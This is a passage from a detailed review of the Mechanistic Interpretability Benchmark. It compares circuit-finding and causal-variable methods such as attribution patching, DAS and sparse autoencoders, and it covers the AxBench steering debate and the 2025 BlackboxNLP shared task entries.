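Most of the team's searches used values from the changed sentence as replacements. For attribution patching on edges, the team also tried each component's average value and an "optimal" constant, which they trained to damage the model's predictions as little as possible.

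### Results

The three middle columns of the table below cover the only model-task pairs on which the team ran every method. The averages are simple means of the published scores over all eleven pairs. Unless a row is marked otherwise, methods that replace values take the new values from the changed sentence.

| Method | Known circuit (AUROC) | CMD: Mary and John, GPT-2 small | CMD: Mary and John, Qwen | CMD: multiple choice, Qwen | Average CMD | Average CPR |
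|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – |
| Attribution patching, edges | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| Same, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Same, optimal constants | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | – | – |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 1.56 |
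| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 1.30 |
| Attribution patching, nodes | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients, nodes | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Learned masks | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | – |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that edge attribution patching with integrated gradients on the inputs performs best overall. Its lead is clear on CPR but small on CMD. Much of the CMD lead comes from the Mary and John task on Qwen, where integrated gradients reduce the CMD from 0.15 to 0.02. For Llama, plain attribution patching does better on multiple choice (0.09 against 0.14) and on the harder science questions (0.18 against 0.22). A researcher who cares about CMD and has little computing time would lose little by leaving out integrated gradients.

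The spread between methods is still far larger than these differences. The best edge-level methods have an average CMD one-tenth that of random circuits, and node-level methods fall in between. The team took this as evidence that the benchmark can separate good methods from bad ones and that the field has made real progress. The results support the first conclusion well, at least for large gaps, but the second depends on whether a better score also means a better explanation.

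### Why exact patching does not always win

Exact patching sometimes does worse than attribution patching, which was designed to approximate it with less compute. On GPT-2 small, exact patching does best, with a CMD of 0.02 and a CPR of 2.30. On the same task with Qwen, its CMD is 0.49, worse than the 0.15 for plain attribution patching. On the known circuit, exact patching does worse than random guessing. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these poor results are partly because exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples.

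The other likely reason is that exact patching measures the effect of each edge separately, and these effects don't add up to the effect of a circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare the problem to Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it anyway, so removing only Suzy's throw doesn't change whether the bottle breaks.

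The name movers and backup heads in the Mary and John circuit are related in the same way. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching the main name movers alone had an effect of only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups. When they repeated the test while holding randomly chosen later components at their original values, so that these could not compensate, the effect was 1.16 for the main name movers and 0.60 for the backups. A method that scores components one at a time can therefore rank backup heads above the heads that normally perform the task.

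Ignoring interactions between edges probably explains some of the failure of exact patching, but a method that takes them into account can still have other weaknesses. Learned masks, which test many edges together, match the best methods on the Mary and John task but do worse on multiple choice, with a CMD of 0.20 against 0.05 for integrated gradients on activations.

### What the rankings depend on

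Attribution patching scores much better with values from the changed sentence than with average values, 0.03 against 0.29 on GPT-2 small. But MIB's evaluation also replaces values outside the circuit with those from the changed sentence, which gives an advantage to methods that search with the same kind of replacement. Mueller and colleagues say they expected the better scores, partly because of this match and partly because the changed sentence isolates the distinction they wanted to study.

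Scores against the known circuit can roughly separate these explanations, because they depend only on which edges are in the true circuit. On these scores the order is reversed, with 0.78 for average values, 0.77 for optimal constants and 0.73 for values from the changed sentence. This suggests that much of the large gap in CMD comes from the match between search and evaluation, but the differences are small and come from one tiny model, so they don't show that average values are better. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites related evidence from the Mary and John task, where each combination of replacement values and measures detected a different set of heads and none recovered the whole known circuit.

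Results on the known circuit differ from the main results in other ways too. Integrated gradients on activations does best there. Integrated gradients on inputs, the best method overall, scores 0.71, the same as information flow routes, which do badly almost everywhere else and have a worse CMD than random circuits on three of the eleven pairs. *InterpBench* had argued that its models are realistic enough for testing because circuit-finding methods behaved similarly on them and on naturally trained networks. MIB's results support this only partly. They could mean that the small model is unrepresentative, or that a method can score well on CMD without finding the right edges, and one known circuit isn't enough to tell which.

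MIB's measure of circuit size puts node-level methods at a disadvantage, because including a node adds all its outgoing edges, whether or not the task needs them. Mueller and colleagues say node-level circuits do poorly on all metrics, but in the full results, node-level integrated gradients have the highest CPR of any method on Llama's multiple-choice questions, 1.87, compared with 1.05 for the edge-level version on inputs. Their CMD on the same questions is poor, 0.33, so the method seems to find parts that help with the task without reproducing the model's behavior well.

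Exact edge patching, optimal constants and learned masks each have results for only three of the eleven pairs, all on the two smallest models. Exact patching and optimal constants took too long, as the team left out anything that needed more than a week. Learned masks ran out of memory on a processor with 80 gigabytes, even with one example at a time. Knowing these limits helps anyone choosing a method, but the missing results restrict what "best overall" means. Integrated gradients on inputs had the best averages among the methods that are practical on a model with 8 billion parameters, but MIB's baselines don't show how the other three methods would have done at that size.

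Results on the private test set mostly match the public ones. On the Mary and John task, which uses new names and objects in the private set, the winning method's CPR for GPT-2 small rose only from 1.85 to 1.89. On the harder science questions, however, its CPR for Llama fell from 0.98 to 0.31, and that of plain attribution patching fell from 0.82 to 0.26, about the level of random circuits. Both methods' CMD scores barely changed. The paper gives no reason for the drop, even though both sets of questions come from the same dataset, so the public CPR figures for this task should be treated with caution.

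Mueller and colleagues meant the baselines as a starting point, and other researchers soon improved on some of them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports results for RelP, a variant of attribution that changes how gradients pass back through the model. Compared with the scores in the MIB paper, RelP had the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on the other two on Llama. Some tasks had hardly any room for improvement. In arithmetic, for example, both edge-level versions of integrated gradients already had a CMD of 0.00.

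Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested their own method on MIB's public data in October 2026 and found that it beat another recent method on CMD. They also added a test, missing from MIB, of how badly the model does without the circuit. CPR and CMD measure only what a circuit can do when the rest of the model gets the wrong values. The new test patches the circuit itself, records how much of the behavior disappears, and subtracts the average damage to the model's performance on other tasks. A circuit full of general-purpose parts scores poorly, even if it reproduces the behavior perfectly.

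## The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark: the comparison of methods for finding causal variables

A circuit shows which parts of a model matter for a task, but not what those parts compute. In MIB's second track, researchers write down a simple algorithm that the model might follow, then test whether some part of the model plays the role of one of the algorithm's variables. This approach is called causal abstraction, and Wiegreffe's 2024 tutorial also covered it.

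### The carry in 17 + 25

Mueller and colleagues illustrate the test with addition. Their proposed algorithm, the one children learn at school, adds the ones digits, keeps the last digit of the result, and carries a 1 if the result is more than 9. Then it adds the tens digits and the carry. For 17 + 25, the ones digits make 12, so the last digit is 2 and the carry is 1. The tens digits and the carry make 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 42.

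The variable to find in the model is the carry. An interchange intervention sets a variable to the value it takes on another input. The original, or base, input is 17 + 25. The counterfactual input is 30 + 47, where the ones digits add up to 7, so the carry is 0. If the algorithm adds 17 and 25 with the carry forced to 0, the last digit is still 2, but the tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so the expected answer is 32.

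To make the corresponding change in the language model, a researcher first needs an alignment, a claim that particular features of the hidden vector, at a particular layer and token, play the same causal role as the carry. The researcher then runs the model on 17 + 25 and uses activation patching to replace those features' values with their values from 30 + 47. If the model answers 32, it agrees with the algorithm on this pair of inputs.

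Other answers would indicate different mistakes. An answer of 42 would mean that the features had no effect, and 77 would mean that they transferred the whole answer to 30 + 47. An answer of 37 would suggest that the features hold the sum of the ones digits, because replacing 12 with 7 changes the last digit as well as the carry.

Mueller and colleagues repeat the test on many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of pairs on which the model and the algorithm give the same answer:

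IIA = (1 / |*D*|) Σ [ *H*(*b*; *X* from *c*) = *N*(*b*; *Π* from *c*) ]

*H* is the algorithm, *N* the network, *X* the variable, *Π* the features aligned with *X*, and *D* the set of pairs of a base input *b* and a counterfactual *c*. The bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. The track uses this to measure faithfulness for every task except the Mary and John task. The team leaves out pairs on which the model gets either input wrong, so the results describe only how a model reaches correct answers.

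One match could easily be luck. High accuracy over many varied pairs supports the fairly specific claim that changing these features at this place changes the answer as the algorithm predicts. It doesn't show that the network follows the rest of the algorithm, and a different algorithm with a variable that behaves the same way would fit equally well. Low accuracy could mean that the algorithm is wrong, or that the researcher looked at the wrong layer or features.

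The choice of pairs affects what a score means. Half of the pairs for addition are random, and the other half differ in the carry but share much else, such as 17 + 75 and 11 + 71. Without its carry, 17 + 75 comes to 82, which is also the correct answer to 11 + 71. A method that copied the whole answer would therefore succeed on this pair, and only the random pairs would show the error. In about half of the random pairs, both sums have the same carry, so the answer should not change. An intervention with no effect gets those pairs right and all others wrong, for an accuracy of about 25 percent.

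### Five ways to choose features

The entries of a hidden vector are only one way to divide it up. A featurizer is an invertible function that maps the vector into a new space, whose dimensions serve as the features. The researcher replaces some of these features and maps the result back to the original space.

Take a hidden vector with only two entries, and suppose that the variable lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8). On the base input the vector is (5, 0), which extends 3 units in that direction. On the counterfactual it is (0, 5), which extends 4 units. Replacing the 3 with the 4 means adding one unit of the direction, which gives (5.6, 0.8). Both entries change, although only one feature did, and swapping either entry by itself would have given the variable the wrong value. For any number of directions, in a formula that *HyperDAS* (2025) uses in slightly different notation, the new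 vector is

*h_b* + *R*ᵀ(*R h_c* − *R h_b*)

where *h_b* and *h_c* are the two hidden vectors and the rows of *R* are the chosen directions, all at right angles to each other.

Mueller and colleagues compare five methods, which differ mainly in how much they use the proposed algorithm:

| Method | Features | Use of the proposed algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Full vector | The whole hidden vector | None |
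| Mask on plain dimensions | Single entries of the hidden vector | Selects features |
| Mask on principal components | Directions along which the vectors vary most | Selects features |
| Mask on SAE features | Features of a published sparse autoencoder | Selects features |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | Directions trained for this variable | Learns the features |

The full-vector method replaces everything at one token and layer, while a mask replaces only selected features. Each feature gets a weight between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the weights until the model's answers after the swap match those of the algorithm. During training, a "temperature" setting falls from 1.0 to almost 0, which pushes every weight toward 0 or 1, so each feature ends up either taking its value from the counterfactual or keeping its own.

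The same masking procedure works on plain dimensions, principal components and SAE features. The last two do not depend on the algorithm, because principal component analysis (PCA) needs only hidden vectors and the team took its SAEs from two public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. An SAE never rebuilds a vector perfectly, so after each swap the team adds back the part of the base input's vector that the SAE missed.

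DAS learns its directions instead of choosing from a ready-made list of features. Training starts from random perpendicular directions and rotates them until the model's answers match those of the algorithm. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the swap as rotating both vectors, exchanging the aligned part, and rotating back. The researcher decides how many directions to use. Mueller and colleagues used 16 for the carry, but for the answer to a multiple-choice question they used half as many as the hidden vector has dimensions.

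Each of the five methods has to be applied at a particular layer and token. The team tried every layer at a few hand-picked tokens, kept the best token for each layer, and reported both the average score across layers and the score at the best layer.

### Results by task

The table shows accuracy for Gemma 2, in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

| Method | Multiple choice: answer position | Multiple choice: answer letter | Addition: carry | Cities: continent | Cities: country |
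|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (93) | 95 (97) | 56 (69) | 75 (85) | 57 (67) |
| Mask on plain dimensions | 63 (84) | 84 (99) | 42 (56) | 66 (71) | 53 (65) |
| Mask on principal components | 52 (81) | 57 (96) | 39 (56) | 63 (70) | 47 (53) |
| Mask on SAE features | 51 (65) | 73 (90) | 42 (56) | 64 (72) | 49 (56) |
| Full vector | 44 (77) | 61 (100) | 27 (34) | 48 (62) | 49 (57) |

In the published results, DAS has the highest average on every variable in the track, for all the models. Mueller and colleagues point out that this isn't surprising, because DAS is the only method that learns its features from the proposed algorithm. On the answer position, the methods rank in the same order in the April 2025 preprint, with scores of 79 for DAS, 56 for plain dimensions, 48 for SAE features and 43 for the full vector.

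For multiple-choice questions, the proposed algorithm first finds the position of the right option and then reads off its letter. Suppose the right answer to the base question is the fourth option, D, and the counterfactual question labels its options Q, R, S and T, with the second option, R, correct. Setting the position variable to its counterfactual value should make the model answer B, the base question's letter for the second option. Setting the letter variable to its counterfactual value should make it answer R. Question pairs like this separate the two variables, which normally change together.

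Replacing the full vector in its best layer scores 100 percent on the answer letter. Near the end of the network, the vector at the last token apparently contains little else that affects the answer, so replacing all of it does no harm. The position is harder to isolate, and DAS scores much higher on it than the other methods. Plots for Gemma show that information about the position moves from the correct option's letter to the last token in the middle layers, and that the answer letter appears only in later layers, so the variables appear in the order the algorithm uses them. Nobody trained the features to appear in this order, so the order is evidence for the algorithm beyond the accuracy scores.

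The city questions come from RAVEL, an existing benchmark that the team added to MIB as a task. A prompt such as "Paris is on the continent of" is completed with one attribute of a city, and the researcher tries to change one attribute without changing the others. If the counterfactual city is Tokyo and the target attribute is the country, the model should place Paris in Japan but still give Europe as its continent. *HyperDAS* describes RAVEL's two scores, one for changing the target attribute and one for keeping the others unchanged. MIB combines both requirements by making half of the prompts about the target attribute and half about another.

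An intervention that does nothing therefore gets about 50 percent on RAVEL. The full vector does no better for Gemma, with averages of 45 to 49. DAS reaches 75 for the continent but 57 for the country, where the other methods average between 47 and 53. Before any intervention, Gemma answered about 70 percent of the city questions correctly and Llama about 67 percent, and the team discarded the rest.

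For the Mary and John task, Mueller and colleagues looked at four attention heads that steer GPT-2 small away from "John". Wang and colleagues had found that these heads carry two signals, one for which name is the repeat and one for where that name first appears. MIB's algorithm predicts the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" as

0.069 + 2.018 *P* + 0.687 *T*

where the position signal *P* and the name signal *T* are normally 1 and become −1 when an intervention reverses them. The prediction is 2.77 for an untouched sentence, 1.40 with the name reversed and −1.26 with the position reversed.

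The score here is the mean squared error between this prediction and the model's actual logit difference, so lower is better. DAS gets 2.20 for the position and 2.08 for the name, compared with 2.45 and 2.82 for the full vector. The team sees this as evidence that the two signals can be separated. This evidence is thin for the name signal, because an error of 2.08 corresponds to a typical miss of about 1.4, as large as the whole shift that reversing the name should cause. Some of the error, however, may come from the model being more confident about some sentences than others.

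### Why nobody found a clear carry

Mueller and colleagues describe the results for the carry as poor across the board, with only faint signs of success. That slightly understates the performance of DAS, which reaches 69 percent in Gemma's best layer and 65 percent in Llama's. The masks reach only 55 to 58 percent in the two models' best layers, not far above the 50 percent that copying the whole answer could achieve if all the specially built pairs work like 17 + 75 and 11 + 71.

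The team suggests that the models may add without using a carry variable, or that they may represent the carry in a non-linear form. DAS and the masks couldn't isolate such a form because these methods replace fixed directions or entries. The team mentions "onion" representations, in which a network distinguishes values by scale rather than direction. Entrants to the 2025 shared task later tried non-linear featurizers, but a sufficiently flexible featurizer can make almost any algorithm appear to fit.

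Another possibility is that the baselines were not as good as they could be. The team did not search exhaustively for good training settings, and the scores changed a lot between versions of the paper. In the preprint, DAS averaged 31 percent on the carry for Gemma, which the team described as chance. They thought this was probably because Gemma splits numbers into separate digits. In the published version, DAS averages 56 percent for Gemma, slightly above Llama's 54, so the splitting can't be the main obstacle. Since the baseline score rose by 25 points in a few months, a low score is weak evidence that a variable doesn't exist.

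### Sparse autoencoders against plain dimensions

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to provide a better unit of analysis than the single entries of a vector. In the result that drew the most attention, a mask on SAE features did no better than a mask on those entries. SAE features scored lower in 15 of the 16 comparisons of layer averages, which cover both models and all the variables with SAE results, and tied in the other, the carry variable on Gemma. The gap was 6 to 14 points on multiple-choice and science questions, and 1 to 4 points on RAVEL.

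Comparing SAEs with DAS favors DAS, because its training rewards exactly what the test measures, whereas SAE training takes no account of the carry or the position of an answer. Comparing SAEs with plain dimensions is much fairer, because both kinds of feature exist before anyone proposes an algorithm and both get the same help from the mask.

Even so, the setup may put SAEs at a disadvantage. The part of the vector that an SAE fails to reconstruct always comes from the base input, so even a mask that selected every SAE feature would leave that part in place. If it contains information about the variable, no selection of features can remove that information. Plain dimensions don't have this problem because they have no unreconstructed part. This might explain why replacing the full vector beat the SAE features on all eight multiple-choice and science variables for Gemma and Llama when each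 method used its best layer.

A shortage of training data is a less convincing explanation. It could matter because an SAE has far more features than the vector has entries, so a mask has more to learn from the same examples, and the multiple-choice task offers only a few hundred. But the team trained on about 9,000 examples for the easy science questions with Gemma, and the gap for the answer position was still 9 points, compared with 12 on multiple choice.

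The more basic objection is that people chose the variables. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the concepts a model uses may not relate to those a person would use for the same task. An SAE might split "the answer is in position 2" into several features that depend on the type of question, and a researcher could still learn something from them. MIB doesn't test whether SAEs can suggest variables that nobody had thought of. DAS can't do this, because it has to be given each variable in advance and trained separately for it. The result is still evidence against the idea that SAE features are the natural units for variables we already know about.

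### AxBench and the choice of features

Another benchmark, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), had produced similar results three months before the MIB preprint. It compared steering methods, which push a model's output toward a concept by changing its hidden vectors, with each other and with asking for the concept in the prompt. It took 500 concepts for each of four layers of Gemma 2 from published descriptions of SAE features, so every concept should have had a matching feature. The model then answered ordinary instructions while a method steered it toward a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

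Another language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so it is zero if any rating is zero. Prompting did best and fine-tuning came second. SAEs did worse than difference-in-means, which just subtracts the average vector for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it.

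The agreement between the two benchmarks has some value as evidence because their tests are so different. One measures control over long passages of text, and the other the role of a variable in a short calculation. The benchmarks aren't fully independent, since Atticus Geiger and Jing Huang co-wrote both papers.

In May 2025 three of MIB's own authors defended SAEs. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that Wu and colleagues had steered with the wrong features. People usually label a feature by the texts that activate it, but a feature that detects a word may do little to produce it. Arad and colleagues therefore score each feature twice. Both scores start from a list of 20 tokens that the feature should promote, which they get by applying the logit lens to the feature's direction. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating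 tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model continues the neutral phrase "In my experience," and calculate

*S_out* = *P*(after) − *P*(before), with *P* = (1 − *r* / |*V*|) *p*

where *p* is the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, *r* is its rank, and |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary.

One feature in an early layer responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school" over and over, as though continuing from "primary". A feature in a later layer has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Few of the sampled features scored high on both measures.

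Arad and colleagues then reran the steering test on the larger Gemma model, with and without the features that had low output scores. The table also gives the original AxBench scores. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses relatively few computing resources, and ReFT-r1 is a method from Wu and colleagues that learns one direction per concept from labeled examples.

| Method | Source of the score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
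|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | Wu and colleagues | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, all features | Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |

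They report a two- to threefold improvement for their filtered features over the original scores. Compared with their own unfiltered rerun, filtering raised the score by 86 percent at layer 20 but only 21 percent at layer 31. Most of the gain at layer 31 came from rerunning the test. They attribute this to different instructions or an unstable judge. The other methods might also have scored higher in a rerun. Filtering also drops the concepts attached to weak features, while the other methods' averages include every concept. The experiment shows that output scores help, but it doesn't establish that SAEs are as good as ReFT-r1.

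A year later, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebutted AxBench in *Steering LLMs?* and proposed a different remedy. They suspected that the feature labels were at fault. Using posts from question-and-answer forums on subjects such as cooking and sports, they matched each SAE feature to the tag that best predicted when it was active, and kept up to 50 good matches per forum. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. Several forums yielded steering scores similar to AxBench's LoRA score, though still below prompting. Their selection originally included the output score of Arad and colleagues. They were surprised that removing it made only a modest difference, because it was the only part of their selection that measured a feature's effect.

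Both replies are much stronger as responses to AxBench than to MIB. Arad and colleagues recommend choosing features by their effect on the output, and MIB's masks already do that, because training adjusts them according to the model's answers after the swap. Jørgensen and Hansen recommend choosing features with labeled data, which MIB's masks also have, because the proposed algorithm gives the correct answer for every example. SAE features had both advantages in MIB and still did no better than plain dimensions. A feature that is good for making a model write about baseball may not match a variable in an algorithm.

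### Evidence from 2026

Later work on steering mostly supports Arad and colleagues' distinction between detecting something and causing it. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports, across several tasks and steering methods, that the features most strongly correlated with a behavior aren't the best choice for steering. Other features that point in a similar direction to a probe for the behavior often work about as well, perhaps because SAEs tend to split one concept among several features. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes the more general point that a stronger correlation need not mean a larger effect from intervening on a feature. This is compatible with Jørgensen and Hansen's results, since features chosen by correlation can steer well on average even if the ranking among them is unreliable.

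Some of the variation may be predictable from the SAE itself. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) measured how close each feature's direction is to those of other features, which doesn't require running the language model. This closeness partly predicted how strongly a feature had to be steered to get a fixed effect, with rank correlations of up to 0.55 in absolute value. On Qwen3 it predicted only whether a feature could steer the model at all, and in deep layers its predictions were weaker.

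Another possible problem is that each SAE feature is a single direction, whereas Mueller and colleagues gave DAS 16 directions for the position of an answer. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) introduces a variant whose features are groups of directions. In the language model Mistral-7B, one group preserves the circular order of the months. Adding a selected group at double strength raised the probability of a month name from 5.6 to 78.7 percent, while adding a random group gave 5.9 percent. For weekdays, the probability rose from 5.0 to 80.1 percent. The controls make this good evidence that the groups affect the output, but the experiment only tests whether the model names some month, a much looser requirement than MIB's.

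*A Benchmarked Diagnostic for Sparse Decomposability of Dense Causal Subspaces* addresses the disagreement between DAS and SAEs most directly. It takes directions like those DAS learns and measures how much of their effect remains when the intervention can use only a few SAE features. As a control, it repeats the measurement with the same number of randomly chosen features. In some multiple-choice cases, the selected features recover the effect and the random ones don't, so a few SAE features can sometimes represent the variable. On RAVEL, random features do about as well as the selected ones, so a high score there is not evidence that the selected features represent a city's country or language. MIB has no random-feature control for its SAE results.

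## The 2025 shared task: who entered and what they improved

MIB's makers chose and ran all the baselines in both of its tracks. In 2025 the BlackboxNLP organizers invited other researchers to beat those baselines. BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025) called for submissions on May 14, a month after the MIB preprint came out. Teams had until August 1 to upload their results and another week to write a report of at most four pages.

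### How the competition worked

Teams submitted through MIB's public leaderboard. For circuits, they uploaded the leaderboard's usual importance scores or sets of circuits. For causal variables, they uploaded a trained featurizer, its inverse, a list of the features that carry the variable, and code that selects the tokens. The organizers scored the submissions on the private test set. Each team could submit twice a week, which allowed more than twenty attempts over eleven weeks. That was enough to tune a method to the private scores, though nothing suggests that any team did.

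Teams did not have to cover every model and task. Mondorf, one of the entrants, lists three mandatory combinations for circuits: the Mary and John task on GPT-2 small and on Qwen, and multiple choice on Qwen. Two of the three circuit teams covered only these three of MIB's eleven model-task pairs.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, the organizers' report, lists ten methods from four teams. Eight of the methods were for circuits, though that count seems to include variants: three ways of combining scores, three ways of choosing edges and two versions of path scoring. Only one team entered the causal variable track, with two methods.

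The four teams came from about three research groups. The causal variable team and one of the circuit teams were both from LMU Munich and shared eight of their nine authors. Another circuit team came from the Technion and included Belinkov and Arad, who were also organizers of the competition. Four of its seven members had co-written the MIB paper. The last team came from the Politecnico di Milano. So only two groups from outside the benchmark project took part. No company lab entered, although companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind do much of the best-known mechanistic interpretability (MI) research.

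### Combining the scores of several methods

Averaging the scores of several methods may be more reliable than using any one method if their errors differ. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with three of MIB's fast baselines: plain attribution patching and the two versions with integrated gradients. All three estimate the effect of patching an edge, so the team assumed that their scores were comparable. The "parallel" ensemble averages these scores, so an edge with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0 gets 0.3. The mean worked better than the maximum, which favors edges that score highly on any one method, or the minimum, which favors edges that score highly on all three.

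The "sequential" ensemble uses scores from a fast method to set the starting values for a slower one, edge pruning. Like MIB's learned masks, edge pruning trains an adjustable value for every edge. The team first scores the edges with integrated gradients on the inputs, ranks them within each layer by the size of the score, and turns the ranks into starting probabilities for keeping each edge. Training then adjusts these values for 1,000 steps. The trained values lie between 0 and 1, so they don't show whether an edge helps or harms the task. The team gets that information from the sign of either the original scores or a gradient computed after training.

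A "hybrid" ensemble averages the three fast methods and the pruned result. Mondorf and colleagues also tried adding information flow routes, but left them out because they did clearly worse than the baseline.

The team chose the edge-pruning settings that minimized CMD − CPR on the validation data. CMD measures the distance from the full model's behavior, while CPR rewards helpful edges. Between these methods, CPR usually differs by tenths of a point and CMD by hundredths, so CPR probably influenced the choice of settings more than CMD did.

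### Choosing edges more carefully

The Technion team used scores from an existing method, integrated gradients, but changed how it built a circuit from them. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) noticed in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* that some edges seem helpful on one sample of the training data and harmful on another. Over ten samples, this happened with 9.1 percent of GPT-2's edges on the Mary and John task and 6.5 percent of Qwen's edges on multiple choice.

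To remove such edges, the team draws ten new training sets at random from the original one, allowing repeats, and scores every edge on each. This is called bootstrapping. With *μ* as the mean of an edge's ten scores and *σ* as their standard deviation, they compute the interval

*μ* ± 1.96 *σ* / √10

and keep the edge if the whole interval lies beyond a threshold on one side. The filter is more lenient than it looks. In bootstrapping, *σ* already estimates the uncertainty of the score, so dividing by √10 makes the interval about a third of its usual width. An edge with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.12 gets an interval from 0.03 to 0.17 and passes a threshold near zero, although about one resample in five would give it a negative score.

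The team's second change is to how edges are selected for CMD circuits, which MIB does by ranking them by absolute score. Nikankin and colleagues found that this can include too many harmful edges, so they reserve a share of the circuit for helpful ones. For a 100-edge circuit with a share of 0.6, they first take the 60 edges with the highest positive scores, then add 40 more from the remaining edges, ranked by absolute score. They chose the share separately for each model and task.

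Their third change replaces MIB's greedy search, which starts at the output and keeps adding the best edge that connects to the circuit so far. Suppose that a circuit may have two edges and that two routes lead from the output back to the input. The edges on one route score 3 and then 1, and those on the other score 2 and then 5. A greedy search takes the 3 and can then complete only the first route, for a total of 4. The second route would have given 7. Integer linear programming considers the circuit as a whole. With *x_e* equal to 1 if edge *e* is in the circuit and 0 otherwise, *a(e)* as its score and *k* as the maximum number of edges, it solves

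maximize Σ *a(e)* *x_e*, subject to Σ *x_e* ≤ *k*

with further conditions that every component in the circuit connects to both the input and the output.

In early experiments, integer programming found circuits with much higher total scores than the greedy search did, but these circuits were hardly more faithful. The team concluded that the edge scores differ from the edges' real importance. Maximizing the total helps little if the scores are inaccurate. This fits the earlier finding that even exact patching, which measures each edge separately, can rank edges badly.

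On the public test set, the team's chosen combination for CMD beat their own greedy baseline on four of six model-task pairs, by at most 0.003. It did worse on the other two, by up to 0.010, so its average was slightly worse. Their combination for CPR also beat the baseline on four of six pairs, with one sizable gain, from 2.27 to 2.51 for Qwen on the Mary and John task.

### Scoring whole paths

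When a researcher patches one edge, the change spreads from there along every later route to the output, so the edge's score mixes the effects of many paths. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, instead isolate the effect of a single path. Suppose that component A sends 3 units to component B, which also receives 2 from elsewhere, and that B outputs whatever it receives above 4. B normally outputs 1, and without A's contribution it would output 0. The method passes this change of −1 to the next component on the path and to nothing else, then repeats the calculation until it reaches the output. In general, the change in what component *b* sends is

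Δ*m_b* = *f_b*(*x_b* + Δ*m_a*) − *f_b*(*x_b*)

where *f_b* is the function that *b* computes, *x_b* is its normal input, and Δ*m_a* is the change arriving from the component before it. In a second version, the first change is the difference between the original and the counterfactual input rather than a complete removal.

A network has too many paths to test them all, so the team searches backward from the output, one edge at a time, and extends only partial paths whose effect exceeds a threshold. MIB requires a score for each edge, so the team gives each edge the sum of the scores of the paths it belongs to. For example, an edge on two paths that score 0.2 and 0.3 gets 0.5.

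As a check, Brunello and colleagues compared their results with the Mary and John circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. The search recovered 97.5 percent of that circuit's components but only 47.6 percent of its edges.

### Which circuit entries beat the baselines

The table shows private test results on the three combinations that every circuit team covered. The baseline is integrated gradients on the inputs, MIB's best method overall, and its private scores are those Mondorf and colleagues report.

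| Method | CPR: Mary and John, GPT-2 | CPR: Mary and John, Qwen | CPR: multiple choice, Qwen | CMD: Mary and John, GPT-2 | CMD: Mary and John, Qwen | CMD: multiple choice, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Parallel ensemble | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Sequential ensemble | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
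| Technion edge selection | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Path scoring, counterfactual version | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The hybrid ensemble made the clearest gain, raising the average CPR from 1.59 to 1.83 while the average CMD stayed at 0.03. Most of the improvement came from the Mary and John task. On multiple choice, the CPR rose by only 0.04, on a test set of 50 questions.

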